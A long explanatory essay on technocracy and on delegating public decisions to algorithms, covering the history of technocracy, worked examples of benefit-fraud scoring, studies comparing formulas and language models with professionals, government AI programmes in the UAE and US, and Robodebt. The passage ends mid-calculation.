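# Technocracy and the delegation of human decisions to algorithms

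## Technocracy, algorithms and what it means to delegate a decision

Technocracy is government or management in which decisions rest on technical expertise rather than popular choice. The word combines the Greek for skill (*technē*) and rule (*kratos*). In the strict sense, it means a state run entirely by experts, which is more an ideal than a description of any real country. In the looser, more common sense, it means expert-run institutions, such as central banks or environmental regulators, within a state that voters otherwise control. In recent decades, some of this expertise has moved into software, and governments, firms and individuals now let computer systems decide questions that officials, managers or doctors used to decide. Delegation means letting another person or a system make all or part of a decision, formally or in practice.

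### From Saint-Simon to the central bank

The idea of technocracy is much older than the word. Plato thought of ruling as a craft like medicine, to be left to people who have learned it. Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825), the French social theorist whom some historians call the father of technocracy, wanted scientists, artists and industrialists to lead society, with rank based on merit. William H. Smyth, an engineer in California, gave the word its modern meaning in 1919. His definition was milder than the word's later reputation, since the people would still rule, and scientists and engineers would be the servants who made their rule effective.

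Thorstein Veblen's *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) went much further. Veblen, an American economist, sketched a "soviet" (council) of technicians that would allocate energy, materials and labour across the country's industries to end idle plant, duplicated work and shortages. It would be a small executive of resource engineers and spokesmen for transport and distribution, advised by economists. Veblen would have barred anyone with business training from every responsible post, arguing that such people can think only in prices and profits and so misjudge production even when they mean well. Yet the chapter's declared purpose is to show that nobody need fear such a system soon. Engineers were loyal employees, Veblen wrote, and the public saw them as "over-specialized cranks" who needed businessmen to supervise them.

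Technocracy had a mass audience only during the Depression. Howard Scott, who had founded a group called the Technical Alliance in New York in 1919 to survey North America's energy use, returned in 1932 with a Committee on Technocracy at Columbia University. His followers wanted to replace politicians with engineers and money with certificates that counted units of energy. The movement was on the front pages of American newspapers for about seven months, until Scott gave a confused radio address in January 1933. The committee split that same month, and public interest soon faded. Historians disagree about whether the movement declined because Roosevelt's New Deal took its audience or because its leaders had never worked out how engineers would come to power. One of its most popular illustrations was about streetcar passengers who kept riding on the dangerous outer platform despite fines.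 The technocrats' solution was to build streetcars without platforms.

What survived was narrower. In the modern central bank, a law or an elected government names the goal, typically stable prices, and experts whom voters cannot remove choose the interest rate that should achieve it. Defenders say that this confines expertise to means, and that it protects unpopular but necessary measures from the next election. Critics reply that the line between means and ends does not hold. A bank that raises rates to bring inflation down quickly is also deciding how much unemployment to accept on the way, and no economic model can say how much is acceptable. (Epistocracy, a neighbouring idea, is rule by those who are thought to know best. Its advocates would, for example, give better-informed citizens more say in elections, which puts the goals themselves in expert hands.)

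### What an algorithm is

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that turns an input into an output. Long division and the calculation on a tax form are both algorithms. The algorithms used for public decisions differ mainly in where their instructions come from and what is done with their output.

An imaginary benefits office pays housing support to 50,000 households. Some payments are too high because of error or fraud. The office's investigators can open about 2,000 cases a year, so somebody or something has to choose which claims they look at.

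The office could use a fixed rule and investigate every claim where the income on the form differs from the tax record by more than 10%. People write such a rule, and anyone can read it and check whether the office followed it. But a simple rule can still cause harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients by doing little more than spreading a year's income evenly over its fortnights.

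The office could instead use a statistical score. An analyst goes through past investigations, measures which features were associated with overpayment, and assigns points to each, such as three for irregular earnings and two for a recent change of address. The office then picks a threshold, and the system flags any claim that scores above it. People choose the features, the weights come from past data, and the whole scoring system still fits on a sheet of paper.

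In machine learning, a program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit past results. The resulting learned model may combine hundreds of features in ways that nobody in the office could state. It may catch patterns that the points system misses, but an official can no longer see why it flagged a given household. Both systems should predict overpayment, which is their target, or intended outcome. But the office only has records of the overpayments that earlier investigators found, and this proxy reflects those investigators' habits about where to look.

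The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) defines an AI agent as an autonomous model that can make decisions and pursue specific goals with limited supervision. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a learned model that produces text, and have access to other software. In the benefits office, an agent might query the tax register, write to a landlord, read the reply, judge whether it settles the matter, and suspend the payment if it does not. Each step depends on the result of the last, so the office cannot list the steps in advance as it could with a rule. The types can also be combined, as when an agent consults a score and works under a fixed rule that forbids it to suspend anything.

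### The parts of a decision

Choosing which claims to investigate involves at least six separate acts, and the office can delegate any one of them while keeping the rest.

| Part | In the benefits office | Handing over this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Recover the most money, catch the most fraud, or correct errors in both directions, underpayments included | The ministry lets a consultancy define what counts as success |
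| Gathering facts | Collect tax, tenancy and bank records | Software matches the databases overnight; staff do everything else |
| Predicting | Estimate the chance that a claim is overpaid | A model supplies a percentage; an investigator chooses |
| Weighing | Set that chance against the cost of an inquiry and the harm to an honest household | Staff estimate the chances; software applies a cut-off |
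| Acting | Open the case, send the letter, stop the payment | Staff pick the claims; software sends the letters |
| Answering for the result | Explain, correct, compensate, take the blame | A contractor accepts liability |

Predicting is different from weighing, though the two are easily confused, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that an inquiry costs £400 in staff time and recovers £2,000 on average when the claim is overpaid. If *p* is the chance of overpayment, the inquiry pays for itself when 2,000*p* > 400, or when *p* is above 20%. If we also count the worry and late rent that an inquiry causes a household that did nothing wrong, and value them at £600, the condition becomes 2,000*p* > 400 + 600(1 − *p*), and the break-even point rises to about 38%.

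With the same model and the same prediction, a household with a 30% chance of overpayment faces an investigation under the first sum and none under the second. The £600 is a judgement about what the office owes to honest claimants, which no dataset contains, and whoever sets the threshold makes that judgement, knowingly or not. If the office just investigates the 2,000 households with the highest scores, its staffing budget determines the threshold and nobody has considered what honest claimants are owed. This is the central bankers' difficulty on a smaller scale, since a minister who orders the office to "recover overpayments" and leaves the rest to technicians is delegating a good part of the policy to them.

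The last row of the table differs from the others because software cannot pay damages, as a contractor can, or resign, as a minister can. Responsibility can therefore pass to other people or organisations, or get lost among them, but it cannot pass to the system.

### Who decides when a person signs

Delegation is formal when a law or written rule gives the decision to the system, for instance by providing that the computer's determination counts as the agency's own. Delegation in practice is harder to see, because a person keeps the legal power and signs each decision even though the system's output has already settled it. For example, an investigator may have 120 flagged claims to clear by the evening, a screen that shows the score but not the file, and a manager who wants written reasons only when she rejects a flag. In that situation, the system makes nearly all the decisions she signs.

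One way to tell whether an office has delegated a decision to a system is to vary the system's output and the case file separately. If the decision changes with the output but not with the file, the office has delegated it, even if a person is formally responsible. A high rate of agreement with the system does not by itself show delegation. An investigator who accepts 98% of flags may be approving them without scrutiny, or she may be a careful reader working with a good model. Only cases where the system is wrong and the file reveals the error can distinguish the two. Staff can also keep control of a decision that is formally automated, by learning what to type in to get the result they want.

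Engineers and lawyers usually describe a human as being in, on or out of the loop. When a human is in the loop, no case opens until an investigator approves it. When a human is on the loop, the system opens cases by itself while a supervisor watches and can override it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody is involved. These terms are useful but coarse. The investigator with her 120 claims is in the loop but decides almost nothing. Even a conscientious colleague with unlimited time is in the loop only for the 2,000 households that the model picked. She is out of the loop for the other 48,000, which she never sees, so any overpayment or underpayment among them goes uncorrected.

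The sociologist A. Aneesh coined the word algocracy in the 2000s, when he studied programmers in India who worked over data links for American companies. He contrasted three ways of coordinating people's work. Markets use prices. Bureaucracies use rules, which officials learn and superiors enforce. Algocracies use code, which determines what a person at a screen is able to do. The benefits office could use any of the three. It could pay private investigators a share of what they recover. It could issue a manual that requires two grounds for suspicion before anyone opens a case, and reprimand staff who ignore it. Or it could give staff a form on which the "open case" button stays grey until the boxes for both grounds contain an entry.

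The grey button works like the streetcar without a platform. Nobody has to know the rule or agree with it, because nobody can break it. For the same reason, nobody can bend it for a household whose circumstances the designer never imagined. Real offices mix all three forms. Later writers, including the philosopher John Danaher, have widened the term "algocracy" to cover any system of governance in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in decisions. Danaher sees it as a threat to the legitimacy of public decisions.

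### Half a government in two years

On 23 April 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to "agentic AI" within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, said the state would assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopted the new standards.

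In May the Cabinet defined each ministry's role and began a training programme for 80,000 employees, Dubai Media Office reported. That month the government also launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, "customer happiness" and technical support. By the autumn there were more examples. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a progress report from the state news agency WAM, describes an Abu Dhabi platform that renews certain licences and medical appointments before the customer asks, and a trade licence that the emirate of Ajman renewed through an agent in July. WAM adds that other services are still in development. Most of the working examples come from individual emirates, while the 50% target applies to the federal government. The examples are largely renewals, payments and registrations, where the rules leave officials little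 discretion.

Percentages are a poor guide here. Dubai's electricity and water authority counts 16 of its 21 services, or 76%, as "AI-enhanced, autonomous", but a single payment-reconciliation framework supports 13 of those 16. The wording of the national target has also changed. When the Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, the aim had become "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The change may only be a translator's choice, but it matters because a clerk with an AI assistant would satisfy the November wording and not the April one. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, thought 50% achievable if it means AI-assisted services, but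 saw problems of trust and accountability holding back full autonomy in complex areas.

Neither WAM report gives the share of federal services converted so far. Any such figure will depend on what counts as agentic, which a self-assessment described in Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* will help determine. Ministers whose appraisal depends on adoption have a reason to count generously. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reported on 27 November that a first group of 17 partners had joined FedAI, the shared platform on which federal bodies are to build and run their agents. A public-facing assistant called Mira is due in March 2027.

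The government has also set limits. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, said in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* that officials had mapped every service and found some tolerance for AI in about 70% of them. They left the other 30% alone because the risk of a mistake was too high. Every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions for continuous audit by people and other AI systems. The institution that deploys an agent is accountable for any harm to a citizen. This arrangement puts people on the loop at most, because a log helps an auditor reconstruct a bad decision but does not by itself prevent one.

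Al Olama's firmest limit was that an agent must not make decisions that affect a person's livelihood. Under that rule, the imaginary benefits office would have to let its staff decide whether to stop payments. The tax-auditing agent is a harder case. If it only assembles a taxpayer's records, it has taken over only the fact-gathering. If it picks whom to audit, it makes the same kind of choice as the benefits office, and the audited business may be someone's livelihood.

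## Why institutions hand decisions to algorithms

The oldest argument for letting a formula decide is that it makes fewer mistakes than a trained person with the same facts. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished clinical prediction, in which a professional reads the file, perhaps meets the person, and combines the information mentally, from statistical prediction, in which a formula or table derived from past cases combines it. He collected about 20 studies that compared the two methods on questions such as success in training, recovery from psychosis and return to crime. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the professional.

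William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and professionals on a larger scale in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), which covered 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, while professionals were substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experience did not help the professionals much, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which looked only at mental health practitioners, found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods across 67 studies.

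The formula's advantage is modest, but even when it is only as accurate as a psychologist, it is the better choice because it costs less to run. It always gives the same answer to the same file, and it weights each fact by how well that fact has predicted outcomes before. However, it can't account for a relevant fact that nobody thought to include. In Meehl's example, a formula correctly predicts that a man will go to the cinema every week, but is wrong the week he breaks his leg.

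The case for algorithms is weaker in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that such rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. No rule in the comparisons both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more people of having the disease. This is probably because a doctor at the bedside sees things the rule doesn't take into account.

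In criminal justice, the size of algorithms' advantage over people depends on how researchers design the comparison. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. Participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) reports a rerun that produced nearly the same result under the same conditions, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so that part of the rerun is probably closer to a courtroom.

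### The New York bail study

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant would not come back to court, so they had to predict an outcome that is later recorded. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to test whether a machine-learning model could have done better than the judges. The model combined many small decision trees and used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. It mainly predicted failure to appear in court. The paper uses the word "crime" as shorthand for this outcome, which makes its headline results easy to misread.

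The main obstacle to estimating defendants' risk is the selective-labels problem, which arises because outcomes are known only for the people whom judges released. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files. The judge jails 40 whose behaviour in the courtroom worries her and releases 60, of whom six miss their hearing. A model trained on those records would estimate the risk for such a file at 10%. But if 30% of the jailed defendants would also have missed their hearing, that adds 12 people and raises the true risk for the group to 18%. A court that relied on the model and released all 100 would therefore see 18 missed hearings instead of the 10 it expected.

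Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. New York's judges receive cases more or less at random, and some release many more people than others. The researchers started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, so they knew every outcome and didn't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done. They then used the model to choose which of these people to jail, until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. Fewer defendants missed court under the model's selections than under the stricter judges' decisions.

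The best-known figures come from a broader simulation, which requires estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If the model ranked all defendants by risk, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Much of the gain came from extreme cases. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

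A judge may care about things other than missed hearings, such as violence or racial inequality, and a model that improves one outcome could worsen others. The researchers found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. But these results come from a simulation, and no judge used the model. Real judges override advice, so 24.7% is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what would happen in practice.

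Later work suggests replacing judges more selectively. In a study of the city's pretrial decisions, described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The true share may be much higher, but the estimate gives a court reason to find out which judges err, and on which defendants, before it hands all of these decisions to an algorithm.

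### Language models against professionals

Building a bail model requires years of past cases with recorded outcomes, but an office can use a large language model without supplying any. This greatly widens the range of decisions an institution could try to hand over. The evidence for large language models is newer and harder to interpret.

Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or the AI system began with a short description, asked questions, ordered tests at a price, and then named a disease. Microsoft's system, running on OpenAI's o3 model, was right in about 80% of cases, compared with an average of about 20% for the doctors, and it spent less on tests. However, the 21 doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books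 or internet searches. The journal also chooses its cases because they are puzzling, whereas most patients at a GP's surgery have something ordinary or nothing at all. The exercise did not measure how often the system would send a healthy person for a biopsy. Newer models would presumably score higher, but these limits would remain.

A legal decision cannot be checked the way a diagnosis can be confirmed. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, in *Judge AI* (2025), gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Rewording the model's instructions did little to make it behave more like a judge. Some lawyers would call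 the model's behaviour impartial, and others would say it misses the purpose of having a judge. More accurate predictions would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what the decision is for.

### When delegation pays

Economists can weigh a delegate's better information against the delegate's different aims. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) models a superior who must choose an action when a subordinate knows more than she does but has somewhat different preferences. Suppose the manager of the benefits office from the previous section must set emergency grants. Households' needs have variance σ², and she cannot observe each household's need. If she pays everyone the average, her mean squared error is σ². A caseworker who knows each household's need exactly but always adds an amount *b* out of generosity has a squared error of *b*². The manager should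 delegate when σ² > *b*². If needs have a standard deviation of £100, she should delegate to a caseworker who overpays by £60 but not to one who overpays by £120.

If the manager asks the caseworker for advice and then subtracts the £60, a caseworker who expects the subtraction will inflate the advice, and the manager will have only a vague idea of the need. Dessein showed that delegating the decision usually works better than asking for advice when the two sides' aims are close. This reasoning does not fully apply to software, because a fixed points system gives the same score whether or not anybody discounts it. An office that knows the system's bias can therefore correct for it and keep the decision.

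Two more terms make the comparison realistic. The system makes errors of its own, which reduce the gain from its information, and somebody has to check it, which costs money. An institution should then delegate when

*G* > *B* + *M*

where *G* is the gain from better information, *B* is the loss because the system pursues somewhat different aims, and *M* is the cost of monitoring. Suppose that a model helps the benefits office find 300 more overpayments a year at £2,000 each, so that *G* is £600,000. The model predicts only overpayments, and staff no longer come across the 250 households a year who were owed £1,000 each. That makes *B* £250,000. If random checks and an analyst cost £200,000, delegation is worthwhile, by £150,000. If the vendor keeps the model secret and a proper audit costs £400,000, it is not.

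An office that never audits will record *M* as zero and *B* as unknown, so the sum will always favour the system. *B* may also be hard to reduce once found. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested commercial language models, and an open model before and after its developer trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. After that training, the open model was much less able to change its recommendation on a business decision when circumstances changed, even when there were legitimate reasons to do so. The training also changed which groups, such as customers or employees, the model put first. An organisation can rewrite its instructions to a commercial model, but it cannot undo the vendor's training. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, adds that organisations find AI attractive even where its accuracy is imperfect, because it saves attention, search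 and coordination. Those savings can justify a purchase even if they are not evidence of better decisions.

### Bias, and the case against deciding by prediction

Another argument for delegation is that it can make decisions fairer. In *Automated Prediction* (2012), the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued that automation can protect minorities from biased officials. An investigator who dislikes a minority, or unconsciously distrusts its members, can find a plausible reason for each inquiry, and the pattern may never be discovered. Software applies the same criteria to everybody, and an auditor can run the same file twice with only the name changed. On this view, people who defend human judgement against automation are also defending the prejudice that comes with it. Even Danaher, who worries about algocracy, argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that resisting it is morally undesirable.

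The bail simulation partly supports Zarsky, since crime, jailing and racial disparities could all be kept down at once. But the protection against bias depends on the records, which reflect where earlier investigators chose to look. If they looked mostly in one neighbourhood, changing the name on a file will not reveal the problem, because the address gives the same information. Automation makes bias easier to test for, but only if someone outside the office can run the test.

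In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to "predictive optimization", the practice of training a model to predict what individuals will do and then making decisions about them based on the predictions. The practice is appealing because accuracy seems to justify the decision. They examined eight systems, in fields from criminal justice to hiring, and found the same seven shortcomings in all of them. Several concern data, such as training records that don't match the people a system is used on, or social outcomes that nobody can predict well. Another is that people change their behaviour once they know what improves their score. Giving people a right to challenge their scores also reduces the savings that made scoring attractive.

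Their first objection is that even an accurate prediction does not settle what to do. A defendant may be likely to miss court because he is planning to flee, or because he cannot get time off work and will forget the date. The model gives both men the same score, and a court that considers only whom to jail will treat them alike. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), by Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah, reports a test of text-message reminders for people in New York City with summonses for minor offences. The messages cut missed appearances by 21% without scoring or jailing anybody, although these cases were less serious than those in the bail study, so the figures are not directly comparable.

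Dressel goes further and rejects risk as a ground for detention before trial. She told Yale Scientific that nobody's liberty should be sacrificed until they have had a fair trial. New York moved in that direction in January 2020, when it began releasing most people charged with nonviolent offences without bail under a new law, whatever their predicted risk. One forecast at the time was that the law could cut the number of pretrial detainees by 43%, about as much as the best case in the simulation. The legislature has since narrowed the law.

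Defenders of these models can fairly reply that officials also predict from poor records, and that most of the seven shortcomings apply to a judge's hunch too. This is a good answer when the only alternative to a model is an official's guess. It is weaker when a legislature could write a rule or a court could help people attend their hearings, because comparing models with judges leaves out those options.

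### Staff cuts, backlogs and competition

Many institutions automate without settling any of these questions because they have more work than their staff can handle. One example is the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and awards more than $116 billion in contracts a year. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of GSA’s Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) listed "significant personnel reductions" among the pressures stretching the agency. In June 2026 the GSA published a handbook for other agencies on eliminating, optimising and automating work. MeriTalk's *GSA Unveils Elimination, Optimization, and Automation Handbook* quotes the GSA's reasoning that agencies have cut their workforces and "must now tackle the workload challenge associated with decreased resources".

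The US General Services Administration (GSA) aims to shift a million work hours to more valuable work over fiscal years 2026 and 2027 combined, according to MeriTalk. At about 2,080 paid hours per employee per year, that equals roughly 240 full-time jobs in each of the two years. Automation is one of three methods in the plan. Accounts of the plan often exaggerate it. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, for example, describes a plan to automate a million work hours annually. The agency's budget request to Congress, *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification*, refers in general terms to automating processes while preserving the GSA's ability to meet its legal obligations.

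AI also accounts for less of the reported progress than it first appears. Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026) reports that in April deputy administrator Michael Lynch said the agency had "identified" about 400,000 hours. By June he was crediting automation with having "unlocked" about 400,000 hours, citing a rise in regular use of AI tools from 15% to roughly 70% of employees. The number of people who use a tool is poor evidence of how much time it saves. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026) reports another 500,000 hours from employees who pointed out tasks that the agency could drop or simplify. By the agency's count, more than half of the savings came from these suggestions.

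Lynch maintained that the smaller workforce had not slowed operations. But by August, current and former officials were saying that the agency's buildings division needed significant hiring to recover from the cuts (Heckman, 2026, *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce*). In November, the procurement arm announced that it wanted 1,000 new employees, many of them at entry level (Robles, 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). A thousand people work about two million hours a year, twice the one million hours that the whole challenge is meant to free over two years.

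Most of the GSA's hours go to routine office work, but a backlog can push software closer to decisions about people. Government Executive reported in August that the Labor Department was looking to AI to help with hundreds of outstanding requests from disabled employees for workplace accommodations. Delay does harm in such cases, and a fast answer of average quality may be better than a careful one that comes a year late. An official at the Department of Veterans Affairs made the case for speed in FedScoop's *GSA playing catch-up with industry on AI and tech, agency head says* (2026), saying that her agency now decides "simple things within hours". Sorting the simple cases from the rest is also a decision, so it matters who does it.

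Competition also pushes institutions to delegate decisions. The GSA's head, Edward Forst, told the same conference that he thinks of modernisation as "just catching up to yesterday", with private industry as the standard. Ministers in the United Arab Emirates will be assessed partly on how fast they adopt agents. The pressure is stronger in war, because an army that waits for human review may lose to one that does not. Savage Minds, citing an official who spoke to *Wired*, reports that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system produced more than 5,000 targets a day during the 2026 Iran war, or about one every 17 seconds, compared with fewer than 100 a day before Maven. If the figure is right, examining each target at the old pace would mean giving up most of the speed that Maven was bought for.

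Individual officials also want protection from blame. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 50%. This effect was separate from any new information about risk, and is consistent with judges fearing a visible mistake, such as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. A judge who followed the recommendation can point to it afterwards. In this study, that protection led to more releases, but a harsh recommendation could protect a cautious judge just as well.

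## How discretion moves from caseworkers to system designers

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose how a rule applies to a case. A judge who follows an algorithm's recommendation to avoid blame still has discretion and can ignore the recommendation. In many large agencies, officials no longer have that freedom, because the software's designers have already made the choices for every case that caseworkers used to make one at a time.

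In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that welfare workers, police officers and others who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carry it out. Rules never fit every case, and staff never have time to apply them all in full, so their shortcuts and exceptions become the policy the public gets. Lawmakers and courts tried to limit this power with appeals, supervisors' signatures and principles such as equal treatment, and computers then reduced it much further.

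### From the street to the screen to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two Dutch agencies. Officials at the first, which handled student grants, knew many applicants, phoned them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave women smaller grants on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

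The agency brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Printed templates needed fixed categories, which in turn needed a standard assessment based on standard information, so automating each step forced the agency to standardise the one before. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. In 1986 a new law laid down the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in students' forms replaced the officials. Nobody reviewed an application unless the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy.

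From about 1996 the clerks began to disappear too, as students entered their own data and the system took income data from the tax authority. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, no employee routinely handles individual cases. The remaining staff design and maintain the systems, manage production, or deal with questions and objections.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge could consider why the driver had been in a hurry. Parliament then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. A camera now photographed the number plate, and a computer sent out a fixed fine. Under the old system, a driver who proved a traffic sign was missing could get a reduction. The new law did not allow such reductions, and the collection agency was not equipped to grant them. At first,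 its notices did not include a telephone number.

In both cases, lawmakers removed discretion as much as programmers did. A law with an if/then structure is easier to turn into code than one that lists interests for an official to weigh. Bovens and Zouridis therefore limited their claim to "decision-making factories", which process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. They also saw gains, since software is not swayed by incidental details such as whether an applicant came by car.

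When software applies the rules, somebody still has to decide what a vague term in the law means, which definition of income to use, and which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis argued that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts had become the new street-level bureaucrats, although they never meet a client. The designers of the student finance system, for example, turned the rules on travel expenses into code in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every case the system applies it to, rather than only one caseworker's cases.

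Eighteen years later, Zouridis and Bovens returned to the subject with the legal scholar Marlies van Eck. *Automated Discretion* (2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Agencies had also come to rely on each other's data. The tax office's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to set means-tested benefits, so one mistake can affect several decisions. Mistakes are also hard to undo. In the systems that van Eck studied, staff could not always delete a wrong entry and had to attach a note to it instead. Some of the software was so old and so often patched that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the code.

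Developers and data analysts had gained influence since 2002. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small team of developers worked in a separate building and proposed their own changes to the system. At the tax office, data analysts looked for patterns that might show which returns to examine. Managers and ministers still had to approve their proposals, so formal authority had not moved. But a manager who approves a new link between two databases may not realise that it changes who gets a benefit. Even where officials still made decisions, the software often selected which cases they saw.

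### Five choices in a scoring system

Student grants and speeding fines follow written rules, which a court can compare with the law. A statistical score leaves more decisions to its designers, because no law states how many points irregular earnings should carry. Suppose the imaginary benefits office wants a tool that finds false claims among 10,000 new applications. The tool's designers must make at least five choices.

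Designers first decide what the tool should look for. A "false" claim could be a deliberate lie or any form with a mistake in it. If honest mistakes count, a father who forgot to report his daughter's Saturday job is in the same category as a fraudster. If only mistakes that cost the office money count, the tool will never find a household that receives too little, so designers who choose this target are also judging whose losses matter.

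No record shows who lied, so the designers need a proxy. They might use every past case in which an investigator imposed a penalty. Some of the penalized households were innocent but paid because they could not face an appeal, and the tool will learn to flag similar households. Designers who choose this proxy accept the investigators' word over that of the people they investigated.

The designers then choose the data. Nationality, postcode and a recent divorce might all improve the predictions, but they have to decide whether it is fair to suspect people on those grounds. The office also has far more data on families who have claimed before than on new applicants. If the designers use all of it, the families who have needed help most often will get the closest scrutiny.

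The designers must also set the threshold. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 claims are false and 9,800 are honest. The designers test two settings:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 160 (80% of 200) | 120 (60% of 200) |
| False claims missed | 40 | 80 |
| Honest claims flagged | 490 (5% of 9,800) | 98 (1% of 9,800) |
| All claims flagged | 650 | 218 |
| Share of flagged claims that are false | 25% | 55% |

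At the lower threshold, three out of four flagged households have done nothing wrong. The tool flags only 5% of honest claims, but honest claims are much more common than false ones.

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches 40 more false claims and flags 392 more honest households, nearly ten for each extra false claim. At £400 each, the 432 extra inquiries cost £172,800, so they are worthwhile only if catching each extra false claim saves more than £4,320. If the office also counts the £600 of harm to each honest household, that figure rises to £10,200. If a false claim costs the office £5,000, the lower threshold is therefore the better choice only when the office ignores the harm to honest households.

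The minister or the legislature could choose between the two settings. But unless somebody explains the choice to them, the analyst who builds the tool will make it, or the vendor will have already made it by shipping a preset value. An analyst who wants to stay neutral might pick the most accurate setting. The lower threshold classifies 94.7% of claims correctly and the higher one 98.2%. A tool that flagged nobody would score 98%, better than the lower threshold, but would catch no false claims. Choosing the most accurate setting means treating a missed false claim as exactly as bad as a flagged honest one, which is a moral judgment the analyst may not notice making.

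Finally, the designers choose the default action, which is what happens to a flagged claim if nobody intervenes. The office could keep paying until an investigator has read the file, or suspend payment until the household proves its case. At the lower threshold, suspension leaves 490 honest households without rent money, while continued payment gives 160 dishonest ones a few more weeks of support. The default thus determines whether households or the office lose money while a claim is in doubt. A fairly accurate tool may do more harm if its flags stop payments than an error-prone one whose flags only prompt a phone call.

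### Robodebt and the invented debt

The Australian Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for past overpayment of welfare benefits without using a score. As a proxy for overpayment, it used the gap between the income that people had reported while on benefits and an average that it calculated from their annual tax records.

An invented case shows how this average could create a debt. Suppose a woman receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from July to December while she looks for work, and truthfully reports no earnings. In January she finds a job, leaves the benefit, and earns A$26,000 by the end of the Australian tax year in June. To keep the rules simple, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. She earned nothing in her 13 fortnights on the benefit, so she was entitled to all of it and owes nothing.

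Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, which makes A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$100

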